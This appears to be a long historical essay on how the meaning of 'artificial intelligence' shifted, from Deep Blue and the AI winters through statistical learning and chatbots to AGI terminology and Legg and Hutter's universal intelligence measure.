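IBM itself said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, on the grounds that the machine relied on computing power and a fairly simple search. McCarthy was disappointed for another reason. Reviewing a book on Deep Blue for *Science* in 1997, he compared computer chess to a genetics in which researchers had bred fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies". Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, argued in *The New York Times* that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it does not flap its wings.

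Two decades later, Hawley could use Deep Blue as a standard example of "good old-fashioned AI", a common name for symbolic AI. A machine can therefore lose the "AI" label and get it back. In 2019 the main distinction was between hand-written rules and learning from data, and Deep Blue was clearly in the first category.

### Moved goalposts, or a discovery about chess

Many AI researchers regard this history as unfair because critics set a test and then, once a machine passes it, say the test never mattered. Another explanation is that people sincerely believed chess required general intelligence and learned from Deep Blue that it didn't.

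Hofstadter's record supports the second view. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought," and said he now realized that it did not. He had made a testable prediction, and when it failed he changed his mind about chess. He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, because a machine's ability to play without deep thought would not show that people play that way.

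The narrowness of Deep Blue's methods also suggests that chess does not require the core of human intellect. If it did, a champion program should have been a large step towards programs for medicine, law or conversation, but Deep Blue's chips could evaluate chess positions and little else. Early researchers had hoped that techniques from one intellectual task would automate many others, which Haigh says "turned out not to be true".

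The complaint that critics move the goalposts is stronger when a critic first asks only for performance and then objects to the mechanism, as seems to happen in Newell's examples from the 1960s. It also applies to the argument that Deep Blue is not AI because chess does not need general intelligence. That argument is valid only if "AI" means general intelligence, which is one of the word's meanings but was never Minsky's definition. The evidence from chess justified thinking less of chess as a test, but it did not require people to stop calling the program AI. Most of those who did stop were probably using "AI" for the field's original aim without saying so.

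Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, gives one reason such disputes recur. Early researchers had no shared definition of intelligence, so they measured their work by particular abilities, and each research programme judged its own progress. A success in one programme therefore did little to settle the dispute for anyone who had a different ability in mind.

### Two winters, or one

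Researchers also gave up the name voluntarily, and the usual explanation is that it had become embarrassing. They had promised a lot. In 1960 Simon expected machines to be able to take over every human function in organizations in "much less than 25 years". In the standard history, disappointment led to two "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest, which the Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

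The story of the first winter centres on a 1973 report by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, published by Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill approved of practical work on automation and of computer models that helped to explain the brain. He opposed funding the ambitious research, particularly on robots, that was supposed to join the two into one science of machine intelligence, and he concluded that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers once promised. He was therefore attacking the idea that these activities belonged under one heading. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes the standard story and says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Also in 1973, the US Congress barred the Defense Department's research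 agency from funding work without direct military relevance.

Haigh allows that the most prominent laboratories may have suffered, but he objects that their members went on to write the memoirs and give the keynote speeches, so their experience became the history of the whole field. He looked for figures on everyone else. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, after what should have been the five worst years. Total ACM membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by the end one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international conference. In Google's collection of digitized books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common throughout the 1970s.

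An interest group can grow while research grants shrink, so these membership figures do not rule out a funding crisis in Britain or at a few American centres. They are better evidence that the name "artificial intelligence" had not become an embarrassment in the 1970s, since a group with those words in its title almost tripled its membership in five years. American researchers also founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1979. Even the University of Edinburgh, whose work Lighthill had criticised, set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974.

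Haigh accepts that there was a second winter, and the evidence for it is much stronger than for the first. In the early 1980s expert systems attracted private investors, and governments also invested, partly because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. The most famous commercial success was XCON, which began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into assembly plans. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

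Expert systems were hard to maintain because their rules had to change as products changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. As Haigh observes, companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it. Few could afford to, and the market collapsed. The Defense Department's research agency gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and then fell until about 1999. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in books scanned by Google as it had been at its peak.

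Even during this winter, AI publications and funding rose in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and American universities kept teaching the subject. The ACM's 1991 model curriculum included AI and robotics among the ten areas that every computer science student should cover.

### The other names

McDermott had foreseen the change of vocabulary in 1984, in the middle of the boom. At a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI", he described a worst case in which the money disappears and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". He noted that some people were already calling this scenario the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

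Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that some corporate AI groups continued under other names, and that the idea behind expert systems, automating a process by applying encoded rules, returned in the 1990s as "business logic". In October 2005 John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". Markoff was writing in retrospect and did not say how many people did this, but others noticed the same thing at the time. In 2002 the robot builder Rodney Brooks complained of a "stupid myth" that AI had failed, when in his view it was around people "every second of the day".

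Several of the substitute names, however, are older than the collapse, so fear of ridicule does not explain all of them. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, "expert system" and "knowledge-based system" came into general use around 1975, when the builders of such programs wanted to emphasize what was new about them. The names served as a less controversial alternative to "AI" only later. Britain's Alvey programme, a response to Japan, funded such research from 1983 as "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

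The term "machine learning" was already in use in the 1950s. Many of the researchers who later preferred it to "AI" worked on neural networks and had never felt they belonged in a field dominated by symbolic AI. When Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, he invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested. The rest may have disliked AI's reputation, but they also had a larger conference of their own.

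The name "informatics" is the weakest evidence that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence". In 1998 Edinburgh merged its Department of Artificial Intelligence with computer science and cognitive science to form a School of Informatics. The merger removed "artificial intelligence" from the name, but "informatics" is an ordinary European term for the study of computing, and the merged school needed a name that covered all its parts.

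Whether research was called AI sometimes depended on who funded it. The US Defense Department's research agency classed its 1970s speech-recognition programme as AI, while IBM's researchers, who worked on the same problem with statistical methods, did not consider their work AI. IBM's use of the term also changed as the term's reputation changed. In 1997 the company denied that its champion chess computer was artificial intelligence, but it readily used the term for Watson, which beat two human champions at the television quiz "Jeopardy!" in 2011.

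## How the name passed to statistical learning and language models

Most systems that people call AI today learned their behaviour from data, while most systems called AI in 1985 followed rules that someone had written. The methods changed first, often under other names, and people began calling the new methods AI years later. The difference between the two kinds of program is easy to see in a spam filter.

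### A written rule and a learned one

A programmer who builds a spam filter by hand might draw on experience to write the rule "if a message contains the word 'prize', move it to the spam folder". That rule would also move a school's message about its annual prize-giving to the spam folder.

A learned filter starts from messages that people have already sorted. Suppose "prize" occurs in 40 of 100 spam messages and in 2 of 100 ordinary ones, which makes it 20 times as common in spam. Suppose also that one message in five is spam, so that the odds of spam for a new, unread message are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the odds after the filter has found the word:

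new odds = old odds × ratio = 1/4 × 20 = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1, which is a probability of 5/6, or 83%. You can check this by imagining 500 messages. 40 of the 100 spam messages contain "prize", and so do 8 of the 400 ordinary ones. So 40 of the 48 messages with the word are spam, which is again 83%.

Other words work the same way. If "invoice" is half as common in spam as in ordinary mail, a message with both "prize" and "invoice" has odds of 2.5 to 1 of being spam, or 71%. This assumes that the two words occur independently within each kind of mail, which is only roughly true. If whoever runs the filter sets the threshold at 95%, the word "prize" alone would not be enough to mark a message as spam.

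In an expert system like MYCIN, the builders wrote down the strength of each rule, whereas the number 20 in the learned filter came from counting. If spammers give up "prize" and start writing "reward", a programmer has to change the hand-written filter, but the learned one only needs a new batch of sorted messages.

People still do much of the work in building a spam filter. They sort the messages, decide to count words and choose the threshold. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, argue more generally that the human contribution "relocates" as systems learn more, rather than withdrawing.

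### From counting words to predicting them

The simplest language model also works by counting. A program finds every place where "won a" occurs in a large collection of text and records the next word. If "prize" follows in 20% of cases and "medal" in 10%, those are the model's probabilities for the next word. Someone has to sort messages before a spam filter can learn from them, but a language model needs no such sorting because the text already contains the right answer. It can therefore learn from almost anything people have written.

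Counting fails for longer passages. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, so most possible sequences of even a few words never occur in the collection and have a count of zero.

A large language model replaces the table of counts with a neural network, which calculates a probability for every possible next word (in practice, often a piece of a word) from a long stretch of preceding text. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to that word. If the next word was "prize" and the network gave it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At 0.5 it would be about 0.7. The program then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.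 The network uses the same parameters for all contexts, so training on one sentence can improve its predictions for another that no one has written before.

The spam filter in the example has one learned number per word, and each number's meaning is easy to see. A large language model has billions of parameters, and a single one rarely means anything by itself. The filter also does only one job, while a model that has learned to continue all kinds of text can translate, summarize or write a program, because each of these tasks can be done by continuing a text.

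### How statistical methods took over

In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks wrote that almost all AI language programs shared a "strong emphasis on the role of knowledge". This made sense because "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike but have different grammar, and a program seemed to need to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not to tell them apart.

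IBM's speech-recognition group, under Fred Jelinek, showed that a program could recognize speech fairly well without such knowledge. The program used a hidden Markov model, which guessed the word a speaker intended from the probabilities of one word following another. The group needed a lot of text when little was available in electronic form. Haigh relates in Communications of the ACM that its best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

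IBM extended the method to translation in the late 1980s. By about 1992, statistical parsing, which works out the grammar of a sentence from probabilities, was part of mainstream language research and replacing hand-written rules. Ordinary home computers could take dictation by the end of the 1990s. IBM's researchers did not think of their work as AI, though it became one of the main sources of today's AI.

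Within AI itself, Judea Pearl of the University of California did the most to advance the move to probability. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, which apply the reasoning of the spam example to many connected variables at once. A network might link diseases to symptoms and update the estimated probability of each disease as test results arrive. Unlike Jelinek, Pearl wanted experts to define the logical relationships, so that a person could trace a conclusion back through meaningful steps. The learned weights in a system like IBM's don't correspond to documented pieces of knowledge, and Pearl later criticized such methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

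Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which soon became the standard undergraduate text, used the "intelligent agent" as its unifying theme. An agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and an ideal agent chooses the actions with the best expected results. Even a thermostat counts as an agent, in the lowest of the book's four classes. This definition does not depend on how a system acquired its behaviour, so it covers trained models as well as symbolic programs. But Russell and Norvig gave neural networks only one of their 27 chapters.

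Research on neural networks revived mostly outside AI. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on back-propagation, a method that works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how to change each weight, including those in the middle layers. This made it practical to train networks with several layers, which do not have the limits that Minsky and Papert had proved for a single layer. Rumelhart worked in psychology, and many other neural network researchers came from engineering. From 1987 these researchers had their own conference, now called NeurIPS, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI meeting. By then "machine learning" was the name of a separate field.

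Neural networks had practical uses well before they became famous. Bell Labs' system for recognizing handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students began a summer project at Microsoft and within months matched a transcription system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

In 2012, a result at ImageNet, a competition in which programs identify what is in a photograph, convinced nearly everyone. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had built AlexNet, a many-layered network that ran on graphics processors. It did far better than all the other entries, some of which used specialized algorithms that their designers had refined for years. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), attribute the success of such networks mostly to cheaper chips and abundant data on the web. In December 2012, Microsoft,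 Google, DeepMind and Baidu bid for the company that Hinton and his two students had set up, which had no product. Google won with a bid of $44 million.

### How machine learning became "AI" again

Bender and Hanna write that companies selling speech synthesis, transcription, translation and image processing avoided the label "AI" until the 2010s. Erler and Müller date the label's return as a buzzword to about 2010. Haigh writes that researchers switched to the name later, in the 2020s, and finds the switch puzzling. He observes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that the computer industry usually gives new names to old ideas, but here it gave an old name to new technology. He thinks the reason lies outside the universities, where "machine learning" sounds technical and unfamiliar but everyone knows artificial intelligence from films and novels.

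Counts of the two phrases help date the change. For *A Large-Scale, Automated Study of Language Surrounding Artificial Intelligence*, Toney (2021) collected 170,858 news articles and 77,880 scientific abstracts from 2011, 2015 and 2019, each containing at least one of the phrases.

| Texts | "artificial intelligence" | "machine learning" |
|---|---|---|
| News, 2011 | 2,446 | 554 |
| News, 2019 | 187,066 | 103,175 |
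| Abstracts, 2011 | 3,012 | 6,210 |
| Abstracts, 2019 | 22,414 | 59,006 |

Journalists preferred "artificial intelligence" throughout and researchers preferred "machine learning", but "machine learning" gained ground in both groups. In the news, "artificial intelligence" was 4.4 times as frequent as "machine learning" in 2011 and 1.8 times as frequent in 2019. In the abstracts, "machine learning" went from 2.1 to 2.6 times as frequent as "artificial intelligence" over the same period. If researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" in large numbers, they probably did so after 2019, which supports Haigh's date. The evidence is not conclusive, because the counts include only the full phrases and miss any text that just says "AI".

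OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's executives had described it as a "low key research preview", a conversational front end for a language model they already had. ChatGPT attracted users so quickly that OpenAI and Google both reorganized their product plans around chatbots. In his 2025 column, Haigh wrote that anyone at his university who mentioned artificial intelligence was almost certainly talking about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images.

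This was a big change in status for the chatbot. A few years earlier Michael Wooldridge, a prominent AI researcher, had written that "Chatbots of this kind are not AI", referring to programs that pick out keywords and return prepared phrases, as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA did in the 1960s. Today's chatbots work quite differently, and the Pew survey found in 2026 that they are the first thing many people think of when they hear "AI".

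The AI effect has also partly reversed, and solved tasks now tend to keep the label. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists chess programs, machine translation, automatic transcription, recommendation systems and software that matches photographs of the same face among the technologies now called AI. Computers have done several of these tasks well for decades. One likely reason for the change is that the label now helps companies, whereas in 1995 it hurt them. There are still exceptions, and Bender and Hanna point out that nobody sells calculators as AI.

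### The company the word keeps

Several groups of researchers have measured how the use of "AI" changed. The longest record comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), which covers more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in total. Three paid workers rated how closely each paragraph related to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked any specific hopes or fears. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI.

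The share fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009, so the ImageNet result of 2012 cannot have started the rise. Fast and Horvitz mention the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting where researchers discussed the risks of AI, but they do not claim to know the cause. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

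They also looked for the subject keywords most strongly associated with AI articles. These included "space weapons" in 1986–1989, "chess" in 1995–1999, "search engines" in 2005–2009 and "driverless vehicles" in 2010–2015. So the newspaper associated chess with AI in the years when IBM was denying the connection. These keywords are only a selection, and a keyword could qualify with as few as two AI articles, so a single news event can account for an entry.

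Toney looked more closely, at the five words on either side of each phrase. The strength of an association is its mutual information:

I(w₁, w₂) = log₂ [ P(w₁, w₂) / (P(w₁) P(w₂)) ]

Here P(w₁, w₂) is the probability that the two terms occur close together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. Zero means no association, and each additional point doubles the ratio. In the 2011 news, "siri", the name of Apple's new voice assistant, scored 12.1, meaning it occurred near the phrases more than 4,000 times as often as expected by chance. By 2015 "azure", Microsoft's cloud service, was among the top five. The neighbouring words changed less in the scientific abstracts, where 10 of the 15 most frequent were the same in all three years, compared with 4 in the news. The strongest associations in the abstracts were with technical words such as "supervised"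 and "classifiers".

Journalists seem to associate AI with products, while researchers associate it with methods. But Toney combined the neighbours of "artificial intelligence" with those of "machine learning", so the lists cannot show whether the two phrases had different neighbours.

The clearest picture of recent change comes from Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026), in *DHPLT*, a collection of web pages in 41 languages. For English they took a million pages from each of three periods and trained a separate set of word vectors on each. Listed alphabetically, these are the five words whose vectors were closest to that of "AI" in each period:

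| Period | Closest words |
|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | animations, FPS, multiplayer, NPCs, RPG |
| 2020–2021 | chatbots, intelligence, IoT, robotics, RPA |
| 2024 | AI's, ChatGPT, GenAI, generative, LLMs |

The words for 2011–2015 come from video games. NPCs are characters that the computer controls, and RPG and FPS are types of game. In the list for 2020–2021, IoT is the "internet of things", meaning networked household and industrial devices, and RPA is software that automates office routines. The words on Spanish pages showed a similar shift from games to ChatGPT. The Russian abbreviation was too rare in the first period to get a vector.

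By a second measure, the larger shift in the English use of "AI" seems to have come before ChatGPT. Fedorova and colleagues calculated the average distance between uses of the term in different periods, where a higher number means less similar contexts. In English, the distance was 0.55 between the first and second periods and 0.48 between the second and third. In Spanish, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.57 and 0.58. For comparison, the legal term "jurisdiction" scored about 0.45 and 0.44 in English, which suggests that much of any such distance is ordinary variety in how people use a word.

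The dates are also imprecise, because they record when a program downloaded each page, and a page downloaded in 2024 may be twenty years old. Old pages appear in every period, which probably makes the changes look smaller than they were.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. Some of the rise may come from using Google to find the articles, since its search engine may favour recent pages.

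They then used a program to label the role that "AI" and "ChatGPT" played in each sentence, such as speaker, tool or helper. Only three of the ten most common roles for "ChatGPT" were also among the most common for "AI". Writers treated ChatGPT mainly as something that communicates, and AI more often as a tool or a subject of research. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT did not become "entirely synonymous with AI upon arrival". Their data end in May 2023, so writers may have come to use the two terms more similarly since then.

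The tone changed more clearly. For each half of the year, two readers independently judged 200 sentences about danger. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from the first half, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from the second.

In these studies, the meaning of "AI" depends heavily on whose writing is counted. In the first half of the 2010s, the term was associated with game characters on the web, with driverless vehicles in the *New York Times*, and with the words "supervised" and "classifiers" in scientific abstracts. The differences between communities in those years are about as striking as the changes over time within any one of them.

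Word counts also cannot distinguish a new meaning from a new favourite example. If "ChatGPT" occurs near "AI" in most articles, "AI" may have come to mean chatbots, or it may still mean a large family of technologies, with people mostly writing about one of them. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether they would also apply the word to a chess program or a thermostat. Surveys come closer to doing this. Toney cites a survey of 1,078 people in Britain, published in 2019, in which a quarter of those who had heard of AI defined it in terms of robots. In Pew's American survey of 2026, only 8% thought first of robots or science fiction. The countries and questions were different, but the drop is consistent with chatbots having replaced robots as the typical example.

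### Objections to the label

Some critics think these technologies should never have been called AI. One of them, Michael Jordan, who works on statistics and machine learning at Berkeley, argued in a 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, that most of what the public calls AI is what researchers had long called machine learning, and that its difficult problems belong to statistics and engineering.

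Jordan's main example was a prenatal scan of his own child. A geneticist saw white spots near the heart and said they raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. The figure came from a study done about ten years earlier with a lower-resolution scanner. Jordan suspected that the newer scanner was showing spots the older one would have missed, in which case the old statistics did not apply. To prevent such an error, someone has to keep track of where data came from and how it was measured. A machine that imitates human thought would not help much with this, and Jordan feared that the name "AI" draws attention and talent towards imitation.

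Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, calls Jordan's complaint accurate but says the world "went in a completely different direction". Language models do imitate people, at least in conversation, so Jordan's description fits the field less well than it did in 2019. But a hospital could still make the same mistake with a scan today, even with a much better model.

In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects to the assumption that AI is one thing, and asks how people came to agree on this while disagreeing about nearly everything else to do with AI. Two people who argue over whether AI will cure diseases or destroy jobs both assume there is a single thing that will do so. In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Suchman describes "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting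 statistical correlations from large datasets. She thinks "strategic vagueness" about the term serves its promoters, because it lets journalists and policymakers suppose that someone else knows what it refers to. In an abstract that Language Log reproduced in August 2026, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni make a similar charge against related words such as "hallucination" and "agent". They argue that these words have a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one, and that writers benefit from leaving both meanings open.

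Bender and Hanna call AI "a marketing term", which they say sellers use when they will profit if customers believe that a product resembles a human mind. They divide what goes by the name into five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying things, recommending things, converting one format into another (as in transcription and translation), and generating text and images. They argue that a single label is harmful because it leads people who trust one kind to trust another. Someone impressed by a fluent chatbot may more readily accept an automated decision about who gets social benefits, although the two systems may have almost nothing in common. They recommend saying "automation" instead and asking what is being automated.

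That is a good question to ask about any product. The argument behind it is strongest for systems that share no abilities, such as a program that predicts the shape of proteins and one that screens job applicants. Bender's encyclopedia article applies the same reasoning to translation and conversation and says that all these systems are "purpose-built". This is much less convincing for language models, since one model can now translate, hold a conversation and write software. Marketing also cannot fully explain the name. University researchers kept using it through years when it put investors off, and Bender's own article treats AI as a research field before it considers AI as a "parlor trick".

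Haigh makes a related but more historical claim, that AI is a brand. According to the abstract of his talk *Artificial Intelligence: The Brand That Wouldn't Die*, a "rotating cast of technologies" has been called AI since 1955, and these technologies have had little to do with one another or with human thought. In his 2025 column, he argues that the name also changes what people believe. He asks readers to imagine that deep learning had never been relabelled as AI. People who heard a warning that "large language models will kill us all" would then ask how, whereas a warning about artificial intelligence seems plausible because of films.

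His other example is Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the opposing lawyers questioned them, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too. Haigh thinks science fiction had taught people to expect a machine obsessed with facts. He may be right, but ChatGPT's fluency may have been enough to mislead Schwartz even if nobody had called it artificial intelligence. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy for her conversations with ELIZA, even though it had only a woman's name and a few simple rules.

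The usual reply to all these critics is that learning machines belonged to AI from the start. The 1955 proposal included neuron nets and a machine that learns by trial and error, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from experience in the 1950s. On this view, statistical learning returned to a programme that symbolic methods had dominated for a few decades, rather than taking over someone else's name.

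The reply works well against the idea that "AI" is the wrong word for learning from data, and less well against the charge that the name covers too much. Bender also mentions the neural networks in the 1955 proposal, but as evidence that AI has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Whether their inclusion counts for or against the name depends on whether one expects a field to be united by its methods or by its aim.

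The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the beginning. That name accurately describes the spam filter, but not the symbolic programs. Haigh points out that the methods dominant from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability".

The reply also exaggerates the continuity. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek has argued that pattern recognition researchers had always formed a community largely separate from AI, whereas Newell thought the two groups had split by about 1965. On either account, many of the people who continued research on learning from data did not call their work "AI".

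## Artificial general intelligence as a name for the original aim

By the late 1990s, a chess computer, a cheque reader and a program that diagnosed infections could all count as AI, though none could do what the others did. People who still wanted to build a machine with the breadth of a human mind, as the Dartmouth proposers had, could no longer convey that aim by saying they worked on AI. They tried several other names before "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on.

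### Strong AI and human-level AI

"Strong AI" began as a term in philosophy. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle used it for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle thought a computer running a program understands no more than the man does.

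Searle's term is therefore about whether a machine has a mind, not how much it can do. A machine with real but very limited understanding would be strong AI in his sense, while the room could answer every possible question and still not qualify. In the popular sense, "strong AI" means a machine with general abilities. A program that could do every office job would qualify, though Searle would have denied that it understood anything. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, use the popular sense when they call the lack of a clear definition of intelligence a fundamental problem in "strong" AI.

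The term "human-level AI" avoids the question of whether machines have minds. In 2005, Nils Nilsson of Stanford proposed measuring progress towards it by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. But the term is clearer about how well a machine must perform than about how many kinds of task it must handle, and Deep Blue was already above human level at chess. Some researchers also saw nothing special about that level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Ben Goertzel, one of the people behind the term "AGI", told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

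### Two coinages, and "narrow AI"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The paper was about the danger of new weapons, and no research community took its name from the paper.

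Others arrived at the same phrase a few years later. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), several researchers had independently concluded by 2001 that it was time to return to the original vision of AI, and they decided to write a book together. In 2002 three of them, Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss, chose "Artificial General Intelligence" as its title. Voss is describing his own part in this, but other accounts are compatible with his. IBM credits Legg with suggesting the term and Goertzel with popularizing it. The book wasn't published until 2007, which is probably why some histories date the term to that year. The name also helped a small group recognize one another at a time when, as Goertzel told Musser, "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines.

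The term "artificial general intelligence" was paired with "narrow AI", for systems that do one thing. People needed the term "narrow AI" only once some researchers wanted to set their own work apart, just as they needed "acoustic guitar" only once there were electric ones. "AI" then became the general word for both kinds, and the original aim needed the longer name. This made some old disputes easier to settle, since people could agree that Deep Blue is AI and add that it is narrow.

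Voss and Jovanović use "narrow" more critically. They argue that much of the intelligence in a single-task system belongs to the programmer or data scientist who worked out how to solve the problem and built in the solution. In their view, a general system has to acquire its own knowledge and adapt when its goals change. They also describe a "Narrow AI Trap", in which a team trying to build AGI is under pressure to do well on a benchmark and ends up using its own ingenuity to get the score. On this account, a system made of a thousand hand-built programs would still be narrow, however many tasks it covered.

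Their history is slightly oversimplified. They write that McCarthy expected machines with general human abilities within a few months, but the 1955 proposal promised only significant progress on some of its topics in one summer.

### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to say exactly what "general" means. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they begin with an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

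Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses its next action from the history of what it has seen and received so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
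- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A polynomial can produce these four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Because simple environments count most in Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that expects simple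 patterns will do well on it.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031.

| Agent | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 0.6 in both | 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Perfect in the complex one, 0 in the other | 1 × 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Perfect in the simple one, 0 in the other | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent that can do only one simple thing scores higher than the one that is fairly good at both, which is surprising for a measure of generality. Breadth alone adds nothing to the score in this example, and an agent would have to master eight 5-bit environments to score as much as it would by mastering one 2-bit environment. But in the full measure a single environment usually has a tiny weight, so a high score requires doing well in most of the simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

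Complexity is also different from difficulty. A very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence formalizes the complaint about "narrow AI" by giving Deep Blue a low score. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the measure, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a crude learner that records how well each action has worked after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher because it would pick up simple regularities in a great many environments.

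The measure has a serious practical problem: no program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Veness worked on an approximation. K also depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter point out that switching computers changes K by at most a constant, which they expect to be small. In the toy case, though, the two specialists would swap scores if a different computer gave the two environments complexities of 5 and 2 instead.

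The weighting is open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It is indeed hard to see why the environments people care about, such as a hospital ward or a courtroom, should have short descriptions.

No particular score on the measure amounts to AGI either, so anyone who wants to say whether AGI exists still has to choose a threshold. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the measure only to argue that intelligence is a continuum, with the human level as one region and superintelligence (ASI) as a higher one.

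### What the current definitions test

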